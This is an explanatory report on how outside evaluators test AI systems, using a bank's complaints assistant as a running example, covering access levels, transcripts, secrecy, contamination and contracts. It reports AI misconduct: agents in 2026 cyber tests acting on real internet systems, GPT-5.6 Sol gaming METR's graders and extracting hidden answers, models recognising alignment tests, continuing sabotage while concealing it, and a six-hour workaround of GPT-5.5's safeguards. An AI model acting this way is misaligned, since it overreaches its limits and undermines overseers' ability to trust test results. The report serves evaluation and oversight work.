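Testing a whole product usually needs some help from the company that runs it. For example, CAISI's security specialists looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can act on a user's behalf, in a joint exercise with OpenAI.

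### What the bank takes on

Even honest evaluators create risks when they work inside the bank's network. Hurel and colleagues list stolen credentials, access that nobody switches off and accidental exposure of sensitive material. They rate the first two risks as medium when outsiders can only send queries, and as high when outsiders can reach the underlying infrastructure, where access is hardest to detect and revoke. They call the ratings indicative and base them on research, public incidents and expert opinion, not on counts of what happened to evaluators. Still, it seems right that deeper access is riskier, which gives the bank a reason to prefer an account that can only query the assistant, unless the evaluator can explain why it needs more access.

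The security work may also cost more than the test. For a test of 400 prompts, the bank has to vet the evaluator, create accounts, build the invented customers and connect them, watch the sessions and close everything afterwards. The expense is easier to justify if the evaluator returns every few months, since the bank can reuse the copy and most of the invented customers.

Liability is harder to divide. If a tester's script deletes records on a system that the bank had said was a copy, each side can blame the other. Hurel and colleagues make the technical controls the developer's job and the contract terms a joint one. They suggest duties to report incidents, and waivers that protect researchers who act in good faith. A bank's lawyers will probably resist a broad waiver, and it could not cancel any duties that financial law places on outside testers. The simplest precaution is for the contract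 to name who checks, before the first run, that the test system is cut off from the live one.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Nobody had made that check reliably in two sets of tests that went wrong in the summer of 2026. In both, evaluators were measuring how well AI agents could hack into simulated computer networks, with the developers' misuse filters switched off, and some agents took actions against real systems outside the simulation.

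According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, and the institute found no resulting harm in the real world. UK AISI had left the internet open so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It had judged this acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents what they could not do online, and in some runs a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules.

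The other case involved Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers. Its test environment was supposed to have no internet connection, and the developers' prompts told the models it had none, but the connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular that neither had noticed. In one scenario, the fictional target company also had the same name as a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says its staff normally check for such overlaps but missed this one.

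Live monitoring of the tests themselves found neither fault. UK AISI's general security system detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff contained it within about an hour. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch that test as it ran. At Irregular the problem lasted much longer. The earliest incident dated from April and came to light in late July only because Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own runs after a separate incident at OpenAI. The real organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

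Six of those 141,006 runs had gone wrong. A reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding even one of the six, and would have needed to read more than 15,000 for an even chance. Irregular adds that the trouble usually came hundreds of steps into a run, in logs already full of simulated attacks, and that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests. Sampling a few transcripts therefore won't protect against rare faults like these. Checking the network connection before the first run would have taken far less work.

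News also spread slowly between the organisations. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models were affected too. UK AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after stopping its test. The Record, a cyber security news site, reported that Meta had disclosed a similar incident at Irregular, and criticised Irregular's account for not giving a total number.

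On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) said it would review how it identifies the riskier outside tests, agrees their scope, and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, credentials, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test and the reporting of incidents. A customer could have settled all of these with its evaluator before the test. Anthropic decided to plan its fixes as if it alone were responsible, which seems the safer assumption for any customer, since each party here had trusted the other's set-up. By the end of August, Anthropic was planning an independent review with METR, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

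A fault in an evaluator's test environment can affect several customers without their knowing. SC Media's commentator wants evaluators to keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment and its network settings. The contract would require the evaluator to report any serious defect in an environment that the customer's tests had used, even if someone else's test had revealed it. The customer could then ask which of its past runs were affected. This would matter to the bank even if nothing had escaped, because the fault may also have changed the score.

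In October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they include single-use test machines and a monitored gateway that allows only approved connections. Organisations should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. Most of this is excessive for an assistant that can only write replies to complaints. If the bank lets the assistant pay refunds, though, its test copy needs a dummy payment connection, and the evaluator should try a refund on an invented account before sending the first complaint.

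## How much of the system does the evaluator need to see?

An evaluator that sends the 400 complaints itself knows that the replies are genuine, but may still know little about how the assistant produced them. For example, the assistant's reply about the double overdraft fee could satisfy the scoring rule even if the assistant had never opened the customer's account.

How much the evaluator needs to see depends on what it wants to claim. It needs to see far less to claim that an AI assistant answers 95 per cent of complaints acceptably than to claim that nobody can persuade the assistant to reveal another customer's records.

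### Levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things a company can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about the model, and time. They wrote about tests of the most advanced models, but most of their vocabulary also applies to a bank. They doubt that one of the three can replace another. For example, a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) is very hard to find by sending queries, even for an evaluator who has all the training data.

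An evaluator can have three levels of access to a model. With *black-box* access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each piece of text it produced. With *white-box* access, the evaluator can see everything inside the model, including the activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs), and can retrain it.

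The paper then combines depth, information and time into three access levels and matches them to the degrees of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. AL1 is black-box access with basic information, AL2 is grey-box access with more information, and AL3 is white-box access with the company's full internal test reports. AL1 and AL2 assume at least 20 working days, and AL3 assumes more.

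AL1 includes the model's raw reasoning, versions without safety training and the ability to turn the filters on and off, which is more than "black-box" suggests. An evaluator that sees only the model's answers has less than AL1 access, so the table below divides AL1 into parts.

| What the evaluator sees | Claims this can support | Claims this cannot support | Can a customer-run test deliver it? |
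|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only (below AL1) | The share of acceptable answers to questions like those in the test | That the system reached its answers properly | Yes |
| Transcripts with tool calls (below AL1) | That the system did the intended work and took no shortcut | What the model considered but did not do | Yes, from the customer's own logs |
| The model's reasoning (AL1) | That the model recognised a test or concealed something | That a model without such signs was unaware of the test | Only if the model supplier releases the reasoning |
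| Versions with safeguards off (AL1) | Which layer stops bad answers, and what happens if it fails | That the model lacks an ability that prompting did not bring out | For the customer's own filters, yes; for the model's safety training, only if the supplier provides such a version |
| Internal documents (more at each level) | Whether the company's account fits the results, and where to test next | How the finished system behaves | Yes, for documents that the customer holds |
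| Text probabilities and retraining (AL2) | More precise estimates; abilities that safety training had suppressed | Why the model behaves as it does | Only if the supplier's interface allows it |
| Weights and activations (AL3) | Stronger evidence that a kind of failure is absent | A guarantee | Only if the customer holds the weights |

The probabilities in AL2 can replace repeated runs when an answer is short. Suppose the assistant must choose between "refund" and "no refund", and chooses correctly with probability *p*. Estimating *p* from *n* runs gives a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 3 percentage points for *p* = 0.9 and 100 runs. An evaluator that can read the probabilities gets *p* from a single run. This doesn't work for whole letters, because a customer would accept thousands of differently worded letters and the model gives each a tiny probability.

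### Why a score needs a transcript

METR's work on AI agents gives the clearest numbers on what transcripts add to an evaluation. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR gives an agent more than a hundred software tasks, with six attempts at each, and knows roughly how long each task takes a human expert. It fits a curve of the agent's success rate against task length. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

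OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's time horizon was first estimated at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had used shortcuts to achieve some of its successes. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

OpenAI's next models made the problem worse. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that would mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

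| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement, and its current tasks do not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The estimate varies so much because a strong model passes most of the short tasks, so a few attempts at the longest ones determine where the curve crosses 50 per cent. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of those long tasks.

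A customer that ran these tests and returned only the scores could have reported 270 hours in good faith. The evaluator needs the transcripts and time to read them. At METR, software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people check each flagged run. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, from setting up access to the final estimate. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

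Reading all 400 of the bank's transcripts would take 33 hours at five minutes each. To catch that shortcut quickly, the evaluator could search the logs for replies that the assistant wrote without looking up the account. To catch shortcuts that nobody thought of, it could read a random sample of the replies that passed. If the assistant took some shortcut in 5 per cent of them, a sample of 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such reply. Reading can also correct a score that is too low, for example when the assistant is marked wrong for finding no double fee but the evaluator forgot to put one on the invented account.

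All of this is possible when the bank runs the test, as long as its logs include the account look-ups.

### What the reasoning adds

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used this reasoning in a test of GPT-5.5. The test made it clear to the model that high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. A model might try to avoid this by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

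GPT-5.5 did not sandbag (deliberately underperform) in Apollo's test. OpenAI's safety report for the model gives its accuracy as 99.6 per cent, although it had an incentive to score below 50. But Apollo found moderate or strong signs in 52 per cent of these samples that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), compared with 0 per cent of samples without the incentive. In some of its reasoning, the model described the exercise as a sandbagging test. It may therefore have answered honestly because it is honest, or because it had recognised the test. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have had no reason to doubt the model's honesty.

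Apollo saw so much awareness of being tested in Claude 4.6's reasoning that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite this work in setting out research priorities agreed at an international meeting in Singapore.

UK AISI found a more direct gap between reasoning and answers in GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the model partly completed research tasks in which somebody had already begun to sabotage safety work, and tested whether the model would continue the sabotage. According to OpenAI, the model did so in about 1 per cent of cases. In 76 per cent of those, it reasoned about the sabotage but did not mention it to the user. The 76 per cent figure comes from a small number of cases, but it suggests that an evaluator who read only the answers would have missed most of them.

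Evaluators can use a model's reasoning to find grounds for suspicion more easily than to rule them out. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning expressed awareness of being tested in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI points out that the newer model may be less aware of tests, or its awareness may be harder to detect. The percentages are comparable only within the same set of results, since OpenAI's earlier report gave 22.1 per cent for GPT-5.5.

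An evaluator can see a model's reasoning only if the developer allows it. UK AISI had the full reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol but not of the two older models it used for comparison, so OpenAI advises caution about comparisons that rely on reasoning. A bank's evaluator is unlikely to get more access than a government institute.

### Budget, harness and version

Besides the transcript, a reader of a score needs to know how many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, the system was allowed to use. UK AISI tests hacking ability on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. OpenAI reports that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on these tests by up to 59 per cent, and that results were still rising at the highest limit. When results are still rising, the score is only a lower limit on what the system can do.

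The harness matters in a similar way. On OpenAI's own cyber ranges, GPT-5.5 did better with a harness that condensed earlier parts of a long task while keeping what the model needed. The exact version matters too. UK AISI tested a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which still had the same name, and in three of ten attempts it completed a range that no model had solved before.

OpenAI matches the test set-up to the claim. To find out the most a system can do, the evaluator should use the best harness and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. The bank's claim is more ordinary. It concerns how the assistant treats customers at the settings they get, so testing with a larger budget than the live system has would make the assistant look better than it is. A test run by the bank has an advantage here, because the bank's own software is the correct harness. But the evaluator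 still needs a record of the settings, such as how long the model may reason and how many look-ups it may make.

Testing whether a fraudster could extract another customer's details calls for a different amount of effort, as much as a fraudster would be willing to put in. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests, and their method then worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. Testers who stopped after an afternoon might have reported that the safeguards held. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration fault, so the institute could not check that the final set-up worked.

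### Switching the safeguards off

An evaluator that sees only the finished product can't tell how much the system depends on its filter. Suppose one bank's assistant gives 12 bad replies to 400 complaints with its filter on and 60 with it off, while another's gives 12 with it on and 14 with it off. Both get the same score with their filters on, but the first bank's filter catches 48 of 60 bad replies, so a wording that gets past the filter would do much more damage there.

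Either bank can turn off its own filter, even in a customer-run test, but it cannot remove the safety training the supplier built into the model. Only the developer can provide a version without that training, as OpenAI seems to have done when it gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The case for looking inside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the first full case that seeing only a system's outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their main argument is that there are too many possible inputs to test them all, so testing can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of queries can rule one out without further assumptions.

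The bank's test shows how much those assumptions matter. Suppose all 400 replies are acceptable. If the items resemble real complaints, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of bad replies is below 0.75 per cent, because at that rate the chance of seeing none in 400 is 0.9925^400, or about 5 per cent. With 100,000 complaints a year, the assistant could still give almost 750 bad replies. The evaluator has also learned almost nothing about how the assistant handles complaints written to trick it, because they do not resemble the test items.

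Casper and colleagues add that an outsider cannot examine the parts of a system separately, and that a developer who knows the test can fix the behaviour it covers without fixing the underlying flaw. An evaluator also cannot rely on asking a language model why it made a decision, because the model's explanation often does not match how it reached that decision.

With white-box access, by contrast, an evaluator can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards failure. It can retrain the model on a few examples and see whether dangerous abilities return. It can sometimes also support a claim that something is absent. For example, an evaluator may worry that a chatbot flatters users by adjusting to their politics. Black-box testers can only collect conversations and look for signs of this. An evaluator with access to the activations can check whether they contain any information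 about the user's politics. If they do not, the model has nothing to adjust to, which is stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of balanced conversations.

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from models whose weights are public. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model. Casper and colleagues themselves call techniques for reading a model's internals imperfect. Evaluators can now catch some of what Casper and colleagues hoped to find in the activations by reading a model's written reasoning, a method missing from their early 2024 list. This works only as long as models write down what they are doing, so METR counts it in OpenAI's favour that the company does not train its models to make their reasoning look better.

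The same paper argues for what it calls *outside-the-box* access, to things such as documents, training data and the developer's own test results. METR needed this for GPT-5.6 Sol after its own measurement had failed. It used the long-term trend in AI ability and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, in some of which the model concealed misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these. But if later models appear to misbehave less, they may only have become better at avoiding detection, and METR says that no ordinary test before release can settle this without deep access to the company's internal systems.

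### Security, cost and narrower claims

Developers have good reasons to limit an evaluator's access. Charnock and colleagues accept that an evaluator who can see text probabilities could work out parts of a model's design, and that one who works for several developers could carry know-how from one to another. Deeper access also takes up staff time, because the developer has to set it up and supervise it.

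Casper and colleagues think companies can reduce the security risk to about the level they already accept from their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. One of their suggestions is for the developer to give the evaluator full access to a mock version of the model and its data. The evaluator writes its tests on the mock version and sends them to the developer, who runs them on the real one. The evaluator then gets results from inside the model without ever holding its weights. A customer-run test can therefore go deeper than an evaluator-run one over an ordinary connection, though the evaluator has to trust the developer to run the tests properly.

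Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum for any audit and often enough to check a narrow claim. Their example is a New York City law that requires companies to have hiring software audited for bias. The law concerns outcomes, measured by the rates at which the software selects people from different groups. An auditor who knows which applicants to test can estimate those rates from the software's answers and gains little from seeing its weights. Querying the system also gives evidence about the model people will use, which training code does not, because the same code can produce models that behave differently. The method is cheap, and an auditor can repeat the test after the developer changes the model.

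Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box audits cannot show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, which can matter in court. But they also call the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That is too strong for models that recognise a test in half the samples of one condition. It is a reasonable approximation for a claim about an ordinary complaint, which gives a model little reason to behave differently in a test.

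They also explain why a company might want to show more than it has to. An evaluator can presume that a system meets the standard until the evaluator proves otherwise, or that it fails until the company proves that it passes. Take a standard of 95 per cent and the usual 5 per cent risk of error. If the evaluator presumes that the bank's assistant meets the standard, it can reject that presumption only if 372 or fewer of the 400 replies are acceptable. If it presumes that the assistant falls short, the bank needs at least 388. Scores from 373 to 387 prove neither, and the bank's pass mark of 380 is in the middle of that range. Missing evidence favours the bank under the first presumption, so it has little reason to open its systems, but under the second it gains from providing more test runs and records.

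### What the bank can open

The bank can give the evaluator its written instructions, its complaints policy, the records of account look-ups, its filter (with a way to turn it on and off), and the results of its own earlier tests. It cannot give access to the weights, activations or training data of a model it rents. Whether it can share the model's reasoning or the probabilities it assigns to text depends on the supplier's interface and terms.

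The bank's evaluator therefore has access only to the version of the model that is on sale, a level of access that Charnock and colleagues rate below AL1. They object that the supplier's safeguards hide what the model can do, and that request limits can prevent a statistically significant result. The second objection applies to the bank, but the first matters less because the claim concerns what happens to the bank's customers, who also use the model with its safeguards on. Still, the evaluator can't tell how many good replies depend on the supplier's safeguards, so its result may not hold once the supplier changes them.

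The evaluator can make up for a little of the missing access by developing attacks on an open model. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found several of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on a model with public weights and then trying them on the closed models. The bank's evaluator could load the bank's instructions into an open model, look for wordings that make it reveal customer records, and send the best of them to the real assistant. A wording that works is solid evidence of a weakness, but the evaluator learns less if none works, because the open model may fail in different ways.

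The evaluator can cite the supplier's published safety report, and the outside tests described in it, for facts about the model itself. Those tests did not include the bank's instructions, filter or customer records. The bank could ask the supplier for more when it next negotiates its contract, though as one of many customers it may not have much influence.

The bank could avoid the problem by running a model with public weights on its own machines. It could then grant every level of model access in the table, up to the weights. Bengio and colleagues estimate that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, a gap that may not matter for answering complaints. But the bank would also take over the supplier's current work, including maintaining the safeguards, and would have no supplier to ask when something went wrong.

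## What must be kept secret, and from whom?

The more an evaluator sees of a system, the more confidential material changes hands, and each side has good reasons to refuse the other's requests. The evaluator wants the bank's filter settings and records of account look-ups, while the bank wants the 400 complaints and the rules for marking them, especially after a bad result.

Testing involves four kinds of secret. The evaluator wants to protect its *test items*, including the scoring rules. The bank has to protect its *data*, meaning customers' records and business information such as how much compensation it is prepared to offer. The model supplier protects its *technology*, above all the weights. The *findings* are sensitive too, because a list of the assistant's weaknesses would help a fraudster.

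*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines a privacy problem as a case where one party needs to learn something the other wants to hide. The problem is mutual if this happens in both directions, as it does between the bank and its evaluator. The paper argues that most work on access has focused on protecting the model's owner and has neglected the evaluator's secrets.

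### Who sees what

The table lists who sees each secret besides its owner. The first three columns assume a hosted model, like the bank's.

| Secret | Customer-run | Evaluator-run on the customer's systems | Evaluator-run over a remote connection | Model handed to the evaluator's machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | Customer before the run; supplier during it | Customer and supplier during the run | Customer and supplier during the run | Nobody |
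| Customer's data | Evaluator, but only what the returned file contains | Evaluator, as far as its accounts reach | Evaluator, if the replies contain any | Evaluator, for any data the system needs in order to run |
| Supplier's technology | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Evaluator, including the weights |
| Findings | Customer can estimate them first; evaluator confirms | Evaluator first, then customer | Evaluator first, then customer | Evaluator first, then customer |

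In a customer-run test, bank staff can read the test complaints for as long as they like before the run. If the evaluator sends the complaints, they still end up in the bank's logs, and the assistant passes them on to the supplier's servers. The evaluator can keep them secret only by running the model on its own machines with no outside connection. It can keep the scoring rules to itself whichever arrangement is used.

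A customer-run test protects the customer's data best, because the bank can remove names and account numbers before it returns the file. If the evaluator asks for full transcripts, though, these include the account records that the assistant looked up. An evaluator that can log in to the bank's systems might see far more, unless the bank uses invented customers. An evaluator testing over a remote connection sees personal details only if the assistant puts them in its replies. If the system moves to the evaluator's machines, its records or a convincing substitute must move too. The supplier already receives real complaints every day, so a test adds little to what it sees.

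**Supplier's technology.** In the first three columns, the evaluator learns about as much as any paying user. Even the exact model version can be sensitive, because it may give clues about the model's design, but the evaluator needs to know which version it tested. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, so the evaluator could check whether two versions are the same without learning anything else about them.

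Bank staff who run the test have all the answers before the evaluator does, and can probably guess roughly how many are good. The supplier learns the result only if somebody reports it.

### How leaked items lose their value

Once the test items leak, the score partly reflects preparation for them. Evaluators call this contamination, whether the model trained on the items or someone adjusted the system to pass them.

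A partial leak can be enough to raise a system's expected score to the pass mark. Suppose the bank's assistant handles 93 per cent of new complaints acceptably, so its expected score on 400 items is 372. If it always gets leaked items right, each one adds 0.07 to that score, and 115 of them bring it to the pass mark of 380.

Exposing some test items can also compromise the rest. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), warns that developers can use published items to generate similar ones for training. It therefore says that withholding a few items does little to reduce the risk, and that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion. The proportion needed is still in dispute.

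### SecureBio's rules

SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, has published its rules for handling test items. Its tests include the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work with viruses.

SecureBio keeps a holdout set of evaluation tasks that it shares with nobody outside the organization. It regularly runs models on both the holdout set and its other tasks and compares the results. A model that does much better on the tasks outsiders have seen has probably benefited from their exposure.

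The reserve has to be large for this to work. Suppose the bank's evaluator uses 300 exposed items and 100 reserve items, and the assistant scores 97 per cent on the exposed items and 93 on the reserve. The standard error of that difference is √(0.97 × 0.03/300 + 0.93 × 0.07/100), or 2.7 percentage points, so a gap of four points could easily be chance. With 400 items in each group, the standard error falls to 1.5 points and the same gap is unlikely to be chance. The two groups also need to be equally difficult. ARC Prize, which checks some outside submissions in this way, has to allow a gap of 10 points on one version of its benchmark and 15 on another because its public and hidden tasks differ in difficulty. It allows 3 points on the version where they match closely.

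SecureBio also adds *canary strings*, runs of characters that appear nowhere else, to its tests and checks whether any tasks have leaked into the public domain. A developer can filter any document containing the string out of its training data, but this doesn't help if someone copies only the question. The bank's evaluator should also keep the string out of the complaints, since the assistant might recognise it as a sign of a test. An invented name or an odd transaction reference in each complaint would serve the same purpose, and using a different one for each customer would help trace the source of a leak.

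SecureBio does not give companies the solutions or other scoring information for the private tests that it runs itself, and it reports overall statistics so that developers cannot work on particular tasks. In April 2026, it reported that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 per cent on the virology test, which then had 322 questions. OpenAI could not tell which questions the model had failed from that figure. But a customer that may submit as often as it likes can work out individual marks from a total by changing one answer and checking whether the total moves. The bank's evaluator should therefore score only one file per test.

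Companies may not train on any part of SecureBio's tests. An evaluator can't inspect a developer's training data, so it relies mostly on the holdout check to detect a breach.

SecureBio does let others run some of its material. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's developer ran SecureBio's virology test itself, using the 107 text-only questions in a release dated 24 July 2026. That release has 279 questions in all, so the test had changed since April. The developer also marked the answers, so it must have had the solutions. Reissuing a test limits the damage from older copies but makes scores harder to compare over time, as does using only part of it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) had found that developers reported variations of the virology test differently.

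### What the supplier keeps

To test a closed model, SecureBio still has to send its reserve questions through the developer's servers, and the bank has to do the same with its complaints. ARC Prize calls the tasks it sends to such models "semi-private" for this reason. It requires every supplier to agree to zero data retention, meaning the supplier doesn't store prompts or replies after processing them. It also turns off web search, which could carry a task onto the open internet. It accepts that some tasks may still leak over time, and it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

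Suppliers can change these terms. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on condition that it could keep all prompts and replies for 30 days. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, this overrode zero-retention agreements that customers had already negotiated, although Anthropic said it would not train new models on the data. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that ARC Prize declined to run its hidden tasks on the model. A month later ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 5, which the rule did not cover, and published its scores on the semi-private tasks in *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

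In August OpenAI announced a way to check for misuse across many requests without keeping customers' content, though it reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported a reversal by Anthropic in September, but the change was more limited than the headline suggests. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models released in November, still sets a default retention period of 30 days for the company's most capable models. Eligible customers can get zero retention for a limited time, for their own internal business applications. The bank's assistant writes to the public, so it may not qualify.

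Both companies are moving towards storage that the customer controls. This suits a bank that does not want its customers' letters on a supplier's servers. But in a test, the evaluator's complaints are then stored where the bank may be able to read them.

ARC Prize's caution makes sense for tasks that it uses on every leading model. An evaluator that wrote 400 test complaints for one bank loses little if the supplier holds them for 30 days and does not train on them. The bigger risk is that bank staff will paste them into an ordinary chatbot. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) mostly used OpenAI's API because OpenAI trained on conversations from its chat interface but not on API requests. Some of the benchmark's problems had already gone through the chat interface by then.

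### Personal data and banking law

Real complaints make the most realistic test items, but the bank can't simply hand them over. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the bank is the *controller* of its customers' data because it decides why and how to use it. A firm that handles the data on the bank's behalf is a *processor*. Article 28 requires a contract that obliges the processor to follow the controller's documented instructions, keep the data confidential, get permission before using subcontractors, and delete or return the data when the work ends.

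These duties don't suit an independent evaluator well, because it decides for itself which records it needs and wants to keep its transcripts in case somebody challenges the verdict. The European Data Protection Board's guidance on the two roles treats an accounting firm that decides which data its audit requires as a controller. An evaluator that does the same would probably be a controller too, and would need its own legal grounds for holding the records. It can avoid this problem by never receiving the records.

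Replacing names with codes protects people less than it seems to. The bank can reverse the codes, so it still holds personal data. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that coded data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. But a letter about a late husband's account at a village's only branch may identify the writer even with the name removed.

Bank secrecy laws also restrict disclosure, and some carry criminal penalties. Under Article 47 of Switzerland's Banking Act, a person who deliberately discloses client information can go to prison for up to three years. Section 47 of Singapore's Banking Act forbids banks from disclosing customer information except in the cases the act lists. If the bank is the customer and runs the test itself, this information need not leave the bank.

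Outsourcing rules matter more for the model supplier than for the evaluator. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers digital services that a financial firm receives on an ongoing basis. That includes a hosted model and might include a permanent testing platform, but probably not a single two-week test. Contracts under the act must specify where the provider processes data and how the bank gets its data back. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank, a third party it appoints and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. A bank whose assistant supports such a function could appoint its evaluator as that third party.

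### What stand-in data costs

Invented complaints avoid most of these legal problems, but they are less realistic. A person who writes 400 of them tends to give each one a single grievance and a clear request. Real customers mix an overdraft fee with a lost card and a quarrel from last year, and they misremember dates. Masking real letters keeps these complications, but every replaced detail has to match the test account. If the fee is dated 3 May in the masked letter and 12 April in the test account, the assistant will correctly reply that it can't find the fee.

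The bank can measure the loss by combining the two arrangements. The evaluator runs the 400 invented complaints, and the bank's own staff put 200 real ones through the same assistant, mark them by the evaluator's rules and send the evaluator only the marks. If the assistant passes 96 per cent of the invented complaints and 90 per cent of the real ones, the gap is about two and a half standard errors, and the evaluator should not present the higher figure as the rate for real customers. The bank could skew its own marks, and the evaluator has to share some marking rules, though it can share only the general ones and withhold those written for particular test items.

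### What the contracts say

NIST has published the contract for ARIA, a research programme in which people talk to AI systems that stay on their providers' servers. Under NIST's *Data Transfer Agreement*, the provider may record the conversations but may release only its own system's replies. This keeps NIST's prompts from being published, but the agreement does not expressly ban training on them. The bank's evaluator should include such a ban in its contract. NIST must delete the provider's connecting software and access credentials within 60 days of the project's end, but may keep one copy as proof of compliance. Contractors remove participants' personal details before NIST receives the logs.

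The agreement also gives NIST no access to the provider's computers beyond the agreed connection. The application must start every session in the same state and must not adapt between sessions, so it can't learn the test. NIST may publish the anonymised conversations and results, and if the provider pulls out, NIST keeps the replies it has already collected. The agreement rules out use for oversight or certification, so the bank would need different terms for a report to its supervisor.

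The bank also has to check its contract with the model supplier for limits on sharing test results. Software companies have long restricted benchmarking. Oracle's database licences became known for banning the publication of benchmark results without the company's consent. Lawyers call such a term a DeWitt clause, after a computer scientist whose comparison in the 1980s made Oracle's product look slow. If the supplier's contract has a similar term, the bank should get written permission before testing starts to show results to the evaluator and the supervisor.

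Tests of whether a fraudster could trick the assistant need particular care. Anthropic's usage policy and live filters apply to all traffic, even under zero retention, and the company may keep prompts beyond 30 days if they are part of a safety investigation. It may therefore keep an evaluator's attack prompts longer than any others. The bank can warn Anthropic in advance, but then Anthropic will know when the test will happen.

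### Who should learn the findings

ISED recommends giving different levels of detail to the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's owner. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes making some information about biological tests public, sharing some only with trusted experts, and keeping the rest internal.

Suppose the evaluator finds a sentence that makes the assistant reveal another customer's balance. The bank needs the exact sentence to fix the fault. The supervisor needs to know that the fault existed, how serious it was and whether the bank has fixed it. A public summary can describe the type of attack and leave out the wording. If the fault lies in the underlying model, other banks may have it too, so the contract should allow the evaluator to tell the model's supplier.

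Customers can abuse confidentiality to hide a bad score. SecureBio lets AI developers read its reports before publication and point out confidential business information, but does not let them remove results for being unfavourable. When SecureBio leaves something out, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. Whether a customer may stop publication is a question about the evaluator's independence.

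### When the customer disputes a failure

Suppose the evaluator reports 376 acceptable answers, four short of a pass, and the bank suspects that some of the 24 failures are marking errors. If the items and rules stay secret, neither the bank nor the supervisor can prove this. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly complains that when the US government tests AI models in secret, outsiders can suspect favouritism if a model passes and unfairness if it fails.

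The bank has a strong case for disclosure here, and the evaluator has less to lose than it may think, because the bank's logs already contain the 400 complaints and the replies. The bank lacks the list of failures and the rule behind each one. If it gets these, it will fix exactly those 24 replies, and a second run on the same items would prove very little. For a test written for one bank, the evaluator can disclose the 24 failures with their rules, retire those items, and write new ones for the next round.

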